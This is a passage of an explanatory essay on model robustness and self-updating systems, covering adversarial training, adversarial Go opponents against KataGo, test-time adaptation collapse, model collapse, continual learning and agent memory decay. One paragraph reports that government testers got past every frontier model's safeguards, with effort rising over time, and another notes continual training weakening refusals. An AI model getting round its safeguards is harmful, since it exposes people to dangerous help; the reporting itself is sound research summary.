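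In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) sorted image corruptions by whether they mainly affect fine detail or broad patterns of light and dark. Training with noise improved accuracy on corruptions of fine detail but reduced it on corruptions such as fog and low contrast, which affect the broad patterns. A plausible reason is that noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on the broad patterns, which fog then damages.

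An exposure test would thus be positive for some new corruptions and negative for fog. An average over all 15 corruptions can hide this, and it can also overstate the robustness of a method whose training resembles the test. In *On Interaction Between Data Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Image Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built a second set of corruptions that look unlike the usual augmentations. Several augmentation methods did noticeably worse on it than their ImageNet-C scores would suggest. All these networks were trained on image collections that are fairly small by today's standards, so the effects may differ in size for a model trained on web data.

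### Why a hostile change is worse than a random one

Training on random noise gives a model little protection against an opponent who chooses the changes, and a small calculation shows why. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Suppose a model adds these numbers up with weights of +1 or −1, and each number can move up or down by a small amount ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. If an opponent chooses every direction to push the total the same way, the total moves by 3,072ε, about 55 times as far. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it often responds to tiny changes in roughly this way.

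Adversarial training therefore uses the worst change instead of a random one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network, θ its weights and L the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. S is the set of allowed changes δ. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. For each training image, a program searches S for a change that makes the loss as large as possible. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. Because of the search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

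### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Suppose the hospital's score could use either one strong clue that gives the right answer for 85% of patients, or a hundred faint clues that together give it for 92%. An opponent who can shift every clue slightly could push all the faint ones toward the wrong answer and make the score wrong for almost everyone, but couldn't shift the strong clue enough to change the answer. Adversarial training would make the score rely on the strong clue, which would lower its accuracy on ordinary patients from 92% to 85%.

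Researchers usually report a defended model's ordinary accuracy without giving an undefended model's for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every entry. The table gives the averages for the three image collections, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| Collection | Defended models | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to undefended model of similar design |
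|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to the defence itself, since the best undefended models often have a better design as well. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for about half of all the models. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14 points, and the other gaps hardly change.

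A hospital would have to weigh this loss of accuracy against how likely an attack is. If nobody ever manipulates the inputs, a defended model makes more mistakes than an undefended one without any benefit.

### How close defended models come to people

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, whose newest entries date from 2024, classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The best undefended model scores 99.5% on ordinary images, but undefended models get almost nothing right under attack. RobustBench lists a standard network with 94.8% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% on attacked ones. Adversarial training therefore passes the exposure test by a wide margin for new attacks within the same limit. Its benefits don't extend to every other disturbance, though. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, too, made networks worse on fog and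 low contrast.

To estimate human accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues used the 2,629 altered test images that their best model, which scored 73.71% under attack, had misclassified. Three members of the research team classified these images and got about 64% right. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%. This is a rough estimate from three people who knew the subject, and the images had been altered to fool the model rather than people.

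People fall short of 100% partly because some altered images no longer match their labels. The researchers classed 727 images as invalid for this reason, based on answers from the three people and GPT-4. Without those images, the model scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%. The gap remains about 17 points, so invalid images explain people's errors much better than they explain the model's lower score.

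More computing power is unlikely to close the gap with human accuracy soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes and extrapolated the trend, finding that accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The ceiling is uncertain because the extrapolation extends to hundreds of millions of times more computation than their largest training run, but it seems safe to conclude that current methods are too inefficient.

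*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack for a network that had no adversarial training. The network's processing includes randomness, so it needs a different test and its figure cannot be compared directly with the leaderboard's 75.28%. The paper gives 71.29% as the best earlier result for randomised defences, but notes that those defences differed in design and in the details of the attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined seven defences that seemed strong because they had made the attacker's search harder, and broke six completely and one partly. The new result therefore needs to be tested with attacks designed by outsiders before anyone relies on it.

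### Go programs that retrained on their defeats

Image tests set a limit in advance on how much an attacker may alter an image. The board game Go has no such artificial limit, and a program can practise against its opponents for as long as its developers can pay for computing. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. Before each move it examines possible continuations, called "visits", and it plays better when it examines more of them. About 64 are enough for superhuman play.

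*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won by steering games towards a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

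In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They had three reasons for optimism. A Go player has few legal moves, so there are fewer ways to attack than with images. A program could in principle resist hostile opponents without playing worse against ordinary ones. And the weakness is simple enough to explain to a novice in a few minutes.

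KataGo's developer had already begun the most direct defence, which was to train the program on positions based on the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program stopped losing to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the defended program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, and the opponent's win rate rose from 0% to as much as 92%.

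The researchers also found a different kind of weakness. A new opponent led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then prevented it from recapturing. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new opponents to KataGo's practice games, and the researchers trained another opponent that exploited a larger ring.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an opponent in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that opponent. The opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the opponents it had faced in training.

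The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached the level of top human players. The transformer also lost to a ring attack. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original opponent, which had never trained against it.

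The table shows how newly trained opponents fared.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (gift of two stones) |
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% (ring) |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% (ring) |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% (ring) |
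| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% (ring) |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% (ring) |

The researchers started from an early version of the original opponent to train the one that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program. This training took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. The opponent that won 42% came from the ninth round of the arms race, and its training took 26% of the program's computing power.

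An exposure test is harder to design when the disturbance is an opponent that adapts. Each copy should face a fresh opponent with the same budget, because an opponent trained to beat only one of them would make the test unfair. Tseng and colleagues' training records come close to this. When KataGo used 256 visits, a fresh opponent learned to beat the nine-round program sooner than the original opponent had learned to beat the undefended one, so the nine rounds had brought no visible protection at that level. At 4,096 visits, the fresh opponent plateaued at a 4% win rate, while the original opponent had reached 97% against undefended KataGo. The training had therefore made new attacks much harder, but only when the program could also search deeply, and an attacker with more computing power could still succeed, as the ninth-round opponent did.

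Most of the successful new attacks used a ring of stones. People see little difference between the versions and find none harder to defend against than the others. KataGo seems to have learned a separate response to each version rather than what makes a ring unsafe. The researchers suspect this is partly because KataGo practices against an identical copy of itself, which never explores the positions KataGo misjudges.

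Researchers have suggested training on a far larger collection of attacks, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. Finding enough attacks is difficult, because training the opponents over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo. Another proposal is to let the program keep adjusting while an opponent is learning to beat it. At about the same time, other researchers built a network that combined the old design with a transformer. It was more robust than a similar-sized network of the old type but still misjudged some ring positions.

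### Are attacks on language models becoming more expensive?

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, partly on examples of earlier attempts to get around the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but that stronger safeguards had made this take more effort. For requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later.

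An increase of around forty times is a real gain, because many people will give up long before seven hours. But training on attacks may not have caused it, since the two models differed in other ways and companies also use separate programs to monitor requests and answers. Companies guard this subject with particular care, so the figure is a poor guide to safeguards on other subjects.

### "Antifragile" parameters

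Defences of this kind aim at robustness. Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, claim to find antifragility itself inside ordinary image networks. They set more and more of a network's weights to zero, which they call internal stress, and measure its accuracy on normal and attacked images. They then compare the accuracy with a baseline that falls in proportion to the weights removed. In simplified form, their score is

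the average, over all levels of removal, of (share of accuracy kept − share of weights kept).

Weights with a positive score are called "antifragile". Suppose a network keeps 100%, 95%, 60% and 10% of its accuracy after losing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its weights. The baseline is 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, so the differences are 25, 45, 35 and 10 points, which average to a score of about 29. The weights count as antifragile even though the network's accuracy never improved and eventually fell to 10% of its original level.

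The score detects redundancy here, meaning the network has more weights than it needs. Pravin and colleagues found layers in which they could remove every weight with only a slight loss of accuracy, because a later step in the network still passed on typical values from training. They also report that accuracy occasionally rose after they removed weights, which would be a real improvement, but the score does not distinguish those cases from redundancy.

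Their retraining results are more useful. They identified fragile layers from the difference between each layer's scores on normal and attacked images, froze those layers, and continued training only the rest. On all three image collections, the resulting networks were more accurate on attacked images than regularly trained networks.

This comes closer to an exposure test, since information from the stress changed how one copy trained. But the researchers used the same simple attack to choose the layers and to test the result, so they tested the copy that benefited on an attack that had already influenced its training. The attack is also much weaker than the set of attacks RobustBench uses. The experiment is evidence of better resistance to one known disturbance.

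### Stress tests of language-model teams

*When Stress Becomes Signal* studied teams of language-model agents working on a bank's risk assessment. The study used 50 clean requests and ten disturbed versions of each, with contradictory claims, too much detail, ambiguous references or out-of-date figures. Teams with five different designs answered the requests, and an automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

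| Design | Quality, clean | Quality, disturbed | Relative loss | Stress gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% | 0.079 |
| Specialists under a coordinator | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% | 0.087 |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% | 0.078 |
| Debate with a supervising controller | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% | 0.081 |
| Independent analysts and a consensus | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% | 0.098 |

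Every design lost about a third of its quality, and the researchers do not claim that any of them improved. They base their case for future improvement on the gap in the last column. To calculate it, they fitted a model that predicts the judge's scores from the amount of stress in a request, then ran it backwards to estimate from each answer how much stress the team had effectively experienced. The gap is the spread of these estimates minus the spread of the stress the researchers had put in. They take a positive gap to mean that the team's responses contain structure that a learning system could benefit from.

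A positive gap has a simpler explanation. The fitted model accounted for less than half of the variation in the scores. When the researchers inverted it to estimate stress from the scores, some of the unexplained variation would have widened the spread of the estimates, even if there was nothing to learn from the responses. The team of independent analysts had both the largest gap and the largest loss of quality, which is at least a reason for caution about choosing a design by its gap.

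None of the teams learned from the disturbed requests, so the experiment could not show whether exposure made them stronger. The researchers propose giving the teams memory or another way to adapt, then tracking quality over time. To test the effect of exposure, they would also need an identical team that had learned only from clean requests.

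## Can a model update its own weights safely without people?

A model that learns while in use needs a signal that indicates how to change its weights. In ordinary training, this signal comes from correct answers, which people usually supply. A system that updates itself must get it from another source, such as its own predictions, later events or its users' reactions. The choice of source strongly affects how long the updates keep helping.

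### Learning from confidence

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use from unlabelled inputs. Much of the later work builds on a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, tested on image classifiers. They had observed that a classifier's confident predictions are more often correct, and that damage to an image makes predictions less confident. Tent therefore changes the model so that its predictions become more confident. It measures uncertainty as entropy,

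H = −[ p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ],

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has the same share.

For each batch of images, Tent first rescales the signals inside the network using that batch's average and spread instead of the values stored from training. It then adjusts a multiplier and an offset for each signal in the direction that lowers entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and each adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

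On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruption, Tent lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Rescaling alone lowered it to 17.3%, so making predictions more confident contributed only the last 3 percentage points. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for the network that Rusak and colleagues had trained on well-chosen noise, which did better than Tent only on noise. In these short tests, adapting to corruption after it appeared worked better than preparing for it.

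Tent uses no labels for the test images, though people had labelled the original training data. The method also depends on a model that is mostly right to begin with. When Wang and colleagues applied a model trained on photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, Tent cut the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, which is much harder, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

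### How confidence can reinforce an error

The hospital's risk score has two possible outcomes, so its prediction for a patient is a single probability p of deterioration. Let z be the logit of p, or log odds, which is positive when p is above 50%. The slope of entropy with respect to z is

−z × p × (1 − p).

Lowering entropy therefore raises z when z is positive and lowers z when z is negative. A prediction of 60% moves towards 100% and one of 40% moves towards 0%, regardless of what later happens to the patient.

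Wang and colleagues recognised that a single prediction has this trivial solution, so Tent adjusts only parameters that the whole batch shares. But sharing parameters can cause a different failure. Suppose a batch has three patients, of whom only the first will deteriorate, and the only adjustable parameter is an offset added to every patient's log odds.

| Offset | Patient 1 (will deteriorate) | Patient 2 (will stay well) | Patient 3 (will stay well) | Total entropy |
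|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 50% | 1.42 |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 73% | 0.96 |

At first, only patient 2's score is on the wrong side of 50%. Raising the offset lowers entropy because two of the three predictions are above 50%, so the adaptation raises it until patient 3's prediction is wrong too. The next batch starts from the raised offset, so more of its patients start above 50%, which drives the offset higher still. A real network has thousands of adjustable numbers, but the entropy it minimises still has no term for the correct answer.

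### What happens over millions of images

Most early tests of these methods were too short to reveal such a process. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer test, with 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two kinds of corruption, and one gradually gives way to the other. The researchers chose the strengths to keep an unadapted network's accuracy constant throughout a run, at about 34%, 17% or 2%, so any lasting decline must come from the adaptation. They say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network.

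| Method | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Rescaling to each batch only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and EATA include safeguards against collapse. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, but this did not prevent collapse. EATA penalises movement away from the original weights. It did well with this network but collapsed with a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% on the medium runs, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Errors cannot build up with rescaling alone, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

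A short trial can be misleading. A version of EATA without the penalty scored 43.8% on the standard test but only 1.1% on the medium runs of the new test, which is ten times as long. A hospital that tried out a self-adjusting score for a month could be misled in the same way. Monitoring the weights would not give a useful warning either, because Press and colleagues found that they grew abnormally large only after accuracy had collapsed.

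RDumb, the researchers' own method, adapts a model by making its predictions more confident and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches. It works because the underlying method adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy after about 200 batches, and decays slowly. The exact interval matters little. On the images used to choose it, accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 batches and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. The resets ran automatically, but the researchers had used labelled images to choose the interval. Resets also don't guarantee a gain. With another vision transformer, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard runs, below the unadapted model's 9.3%.

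The method that coped best with lasting change regularly resets, discarding everything it has learned, so it cannot pass the exposure test for long. After the next reset, a copy that was exposed to a shock has the same weights as a copy that wasn't, so E is zero.

### Does a slower teacher prevent collapse?

Many methods try to stabilise adaptation with a second copy of the model, called the teacher. The first copy, the student, adjusts its weights to agree with the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

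new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights' direct share in the teacher is 0.999ⁿ after n steps, or 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of the student's past weights, including the errors they have picked up, and those errors affect the targets the student trains on next.

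Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether this slow teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. One such method raised accuracy from 18.0% to 27.3% on a single pass through ImageNet-C's most severe corruptions, but its accuracy averaged only 7.9% over 20 passes. When the researchers froze the teacher at its original weights and updated only the student, accuracy was 28.8% on a single pass and averaged 31.3% over 20. Some of that rise may come from seeing the same images repeatedly, but a frozen teacher also did better on the benchmark of Press and colleagues, which had no repeated passes (27.2% against 1.6%).

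They then applied the change to four published methods on five long tests with two batch sizes, giving 40 combinations. The original methods ended at least a point below the unadapted model in 21 of these, while the versions with a frozen teacher did so in 3. However, the frozen teacher reduced CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C test from 52.8% to 35.4%, because it held back a student that was adapting well. CoTTA's lead might not have lasted. In a separate run of 100 passes, CoTTA with a teacher that updated especially slowly was ahead of the frozen-teacher version after 20 passes but later fell far behind it.

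With batches of 64 images, RDumb still had the highest average over all five tests, 53.3%, three years after its publication. With batches of 10, a method with a frozen teacher was best. Sójka and colleagues found that their methods did worse when similar images arrived together, as would be normal on a hospital ward during an influenza outbreak. Choosing the settings is also difficult, because without labels a developer cannot tell which ones work.

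### Training on a model's own output

The same kind of feedback can arise when a generative model is trained on its predecessor's output. Suppose a hospital fits a bell curve to 100 lactate readings, draws 100 artificial readings from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process. If it calculates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, each round lowers the expected variance by 1%. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original, and very high readings, which belong to the sickest patients, have almost disappeared.

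*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) shows a similar effect, called model collapse. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, the damage was minor.

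Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers rarely throw away their old data. They compare replacing the data in each generation with adding the new output to everything collected before. In a simple linear model whose first generation has an expected error of e, the error after n generations is n × e if each replaces the data. If the data accumulate, it never exceeds

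(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) × e = (π²/6) × e, or about 1.64e.

After 20 generations, the error is 20e if each generation's synthetic data replace the earlier data, and less than 1.65e if they are added to the earlier data, where e is the error after one generation. Accumulating data also worked better in experiments with language models and image generators. This is convincing evidence that keeping the original data prevents collapse, but the result assumes that those data still describe the world correctly. Old hospital records would keep a self-trained model from losing information about rare cases, but the model would also keep learning how lactate related to risk before doctors changed the treatment. Original data, a frozen teacher and a reset to the first weights all prevent collapse by keeping the system close to an earlier state.

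### When later events supply the answer

Some tasks provide correct answers without anyone labelling them. For example, a system that forecasts demand for cloud computing can compare each forecast with the true demand moments later. In one test of such a forecaster, *AdaptLSTM* (2026) multiplied the scale of the data by 1.5 partway through. The average error jumped from about 0.16 to 0.21, a detector triggered an update, and the error fell back to about 0.165 within 30 steps. Nobody intervened during the run, but the researchers had created the shift and set the threshold that triggered the update.

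Gains on artificial shifts don't show how often real systems need to update themselves. *Black-Mamba* (2026) describes another self-updating forecaster and reports large improvements over a frozen copy on synthetic data with changing rules. On most real benchmarks, the two performed almost identically. Tests found material concept drift in only two of the real data sets, exchange rates and road traffic, and the updates did no harm on the others.

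The recorded outcome can itself be wrong. *Learning to Transmit* (2026), on predicting sensor readings so that devices need to send fewer of them, added a steadily growing error to a temperature record from Chicago. At a drift of 0.05 °C per step, a fixed predictor's error roughly doubled, while a predictor that kept correcting itself adjusted to the drift. This is the right behaviour if the aim is to match the sensor, but a predictor that learns only from the sensor's readings cannot distinguish a warmer day from a failing thermometer. If the hospital's blood analysers slowly began to read too high, a model could still predict their readings very accurately while doctors treated patients for a problem they did not have.

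Automatic retraining is already in use where outcomes are quick and easy to measure. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, which predicts how fast machine-learning jobs will run on different hardware in a working fleet of computers. A scheduled program retrains LEAP every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 attempted jobs, and holds back the most recent day for testing. The new version goes into service without a code change. The labels are measured speeds, so nobody has to write them, but engineers designed the inputs, the schedule and the test.

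LEAP learns from the jobs it places, so it influences its own training data. If it wrongly rated one type of hardware as slow, it would send few jobs there and collect little evidence of the mistake. Its 30-day training window helps it follow current conditions, but also limits what it can gain from a shock, which leaves it little chance to become antifragile. Data from an unusual week in January is gone by March, so that week would probably make almost no difference to LEAP by summer.

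In predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when equipment will need repair, outcomes arrive more slowly and are less complete. A breakdown eventually confirms that a warning was right, but when a part is replaced early, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Even so, a 2026 study of predictive maintenance at Bosch reported one of the most favourable results for continual learning in industry. Across 25 product configurations over five years, cost indicators were more than 40% lower than the study's baselines. These savings suggest that the updates were worthwhile, but they don't show that the system managed without people, because they don't reveal who checked the data, chose when to update or approved each version. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that inspect manufactured parts, warns that continual systems can accumulate errors if nobody carefully monitors changes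 in production.

### Products that learn from their users

Users can supply the signal as a by-product of their work. Cursor, whose updates Javed described at second hand, gave its own account in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Programmers accept or ignore each edit that the model suggests. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

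0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company needed only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

Cursor's model learns from live use at a large scale, and no one has to label examples by hand. But Cursor's engineers chose the rewards and ran the process, and users judged every suggestion. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer in a hurry may accept an edit with a hidden bug, and the model then receives the same reward as for a correct one. A rising acceptance rate could mean better suggestions, less careful users or both.

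### Forgetting what it knew

Training on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting even when every label is correct, because it changes weights that earlier abilities depend on. Suppose the hospital updates its risk score for a month using only records from the children's ward. A resting pulse of 120 is common in toddlers, so training lowers the weight on a fast pulse. The score then misses adults it would have caught before, for whom the same pulse is alarming.

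Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its error is (w − 1)² for adults and (w − 3)² for children. Training on adults and then on children ends at w = 3, where the error is 4 for adults and 0 for children. Training on both together gives w = 2 and an error of 1 for each group. A larger model could use age to treat the groups differently, but only if training continued to include both.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) compares the main remedies for forgetting in language models. Rehearsal mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. It counters forgetting most directly, but it requires storing the old data, which privacy rules may forbid. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and needs no stored examples. Other methods freeze the old weights and add a new module for each task. This can nearly eliminate forgetting,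 but the modules take up space and learning one task helps less with the others.

Further training of a language model can also damage abilities that nobody intended to change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which training on a sequence of tasks weakened general ability, instruction-following and safety behaviour. Among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more. Some of the loss was superficial, in that the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task. Freezing the lower layers largely prevented this. When models of up to 10 billion parameters learned new collections of text, mixing in a small amount of the original data kept losses close to negligible. A model that updates itself every night would therefore need a nightly test of everything it must not lose, including its refusals of dangerous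 requests, and people have to decide what belongs in that test.

Many continual-learning methods also need to be told when one task ends and the next begins. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*. Their method estimates which directions of change in the weights matter most for each incoming batch and compares them with those of earlier batches. It updates an existing module if the match is close, expands that module if the match is partial, and creates a new one if the match is poor. To guard against false alarms, it reuses or adds a module only when two consecutive batches lead to the same decision. They report results competitive with methods that receive the task boundaries. However, the training examples still came with correct answers, which are a more important form of human help than task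 boundaries.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, even when forgetting old tasks doesn't matter. Dohare and colleagues (2024) studied this loss of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on a long sequence of small tasks. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture, using 600 labelled training images of each kind. The researchers then tested the network on new images of the same two kinds. The thousandth pair should be about as easy for an ordinary network to learn as the first.

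The networks became worse at learning new tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a model with no hidden layers. The networks had accumulated units that always output zero, their weights had grown, and their remaining units had become less varied. The same decline occurred in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk while the floor's friction kept changing.

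Their remedy, continual backpropagation, works alongside normal training. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. At intervals it picks one of the least useful units and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until training changes them, and protects the unit from replacement for a while. Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs well over thousands of tasks.

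Continual backpropagation makes small resets throughout training instead of occasionally resetting the whole network, and no person has to choose when. In the image experiments, though, people supplied every label, and the program reset the network's output layer whenever a new pair of image classes began. The robot's reward came from a simulator. The method preserves the ability to learn but was not designed to preserve old knowledge, so a system in long use would also need protection against forgetting.

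### A language model that writes its own lessons

SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closer to letting a model manage its own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model was given a passage of text and wrote its own training material from it, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. The model then trained on that material and answered questions without access to the passage. Material that led to more correct answers earned a reward, and the model learned to write more like it.

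| Training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own material, before it learned from rewards | 39.7% |
| The passage and material written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own material, after it learned from rewards | 47.0% |

The gain from 39.7% to 47.0% shows that a model can learn to write better training material for itself, and its material ended up slightly better than a much stronger model's. It learned this from questions and answers that people had written. Once trained, it can write material for a new passage without any questions, but then nothing checks whether the material is true.

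For the scores in the table, the model learned each passage separately, starting from the same weights. In use, it would be updated repeatedly. When the researchers tested this, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, although the model did not collapse completely. SEAL's training did not reward retaining earlier passages. Adding such a reward would require testing the model on a growing stock of old questions after every update, whereas a system that stores new information as notes can leave its weights unchanged.

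## Do agents with memory improve or decay in long use?

An agent can change its behaviour without any change to its model's weights, because the harness (the software around the model) can save text from earlier work and add some of it to later inputs. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital's assistant that the night pharmacy has moved to the third floor. The model doesn't retain this after the conversation, but the harness can save a note, find it when another nurse asks about medicines, and insert it above the question. This avoids the damage that weight updates can do, but notes have their own faults.

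An agent can also learn within a single session from whatever is still in its input, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their inputs grow, covers tools for learning both within and across sessions. Context editing removes old material by fixed rules so that a session can continue, while memory files let an agent store text in one conversation and read, change or delete it in another. Long use consists of many sessions, so it depends mainly on learning across them.

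### Fifty sessions with ten kinds of memory

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured how well such memories work over long use in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. Their benchmark, AgingBench, has six scenarios: research, everyday life, project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email. They tested ten memory systems with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. In the main experiments, a simulated user stated facts during the first eight of 50 sessions. Later sessions added similar facts about other people, and some of the user's details kept changing. The researchers asked the same questions at ten checkpoints and scored the answers by fixed rules.

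Two of the memory systems, Naive RAG and HippoRAG 2, store passages of the original conversation and search them. Three keep a text short enough to include whole in the model's input: a notebook the model edits, a summary it rewrites after every session, and a "consolidating" summary that also keeps the latest session word for word. The other five (A-Mem, MemoryOS, LightMem, SimpleMem and Mem0) use a language model to turn conversations into separate items, then search those.

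### Four ways to lose a fact

Agents can lose details when the harness shortens their memory. In one run, the user said in session 4 that they were loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. At session 8, the brand was at word 136 of the agent's 340-word memory summary. By session 30, rewriting had moved it to word 1,164 of 1,255. The harness limited the summary to 2% of the history's length and cut any excess from the end. It cut between 159 and 630 words in each of the next five sessions, and the brand disappeared from the summary. The agent then said that the user had not specified a brand, and at session 45 it named a different one.

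Interference can produce a wrong answer even when the right one is still in memory. Another user had a budget app, PennyTrack, that worked with ZephyrBank. The user later mentioned that a friend, Alex, had an app called CoinWatch, then said that "it" worked with StarlingBank. When the user asked which bank the budget app worked with, Naive RAG's search found both statements about banks but not the sentences that linked StarlingBank to Alex's app. The agent answered StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank.

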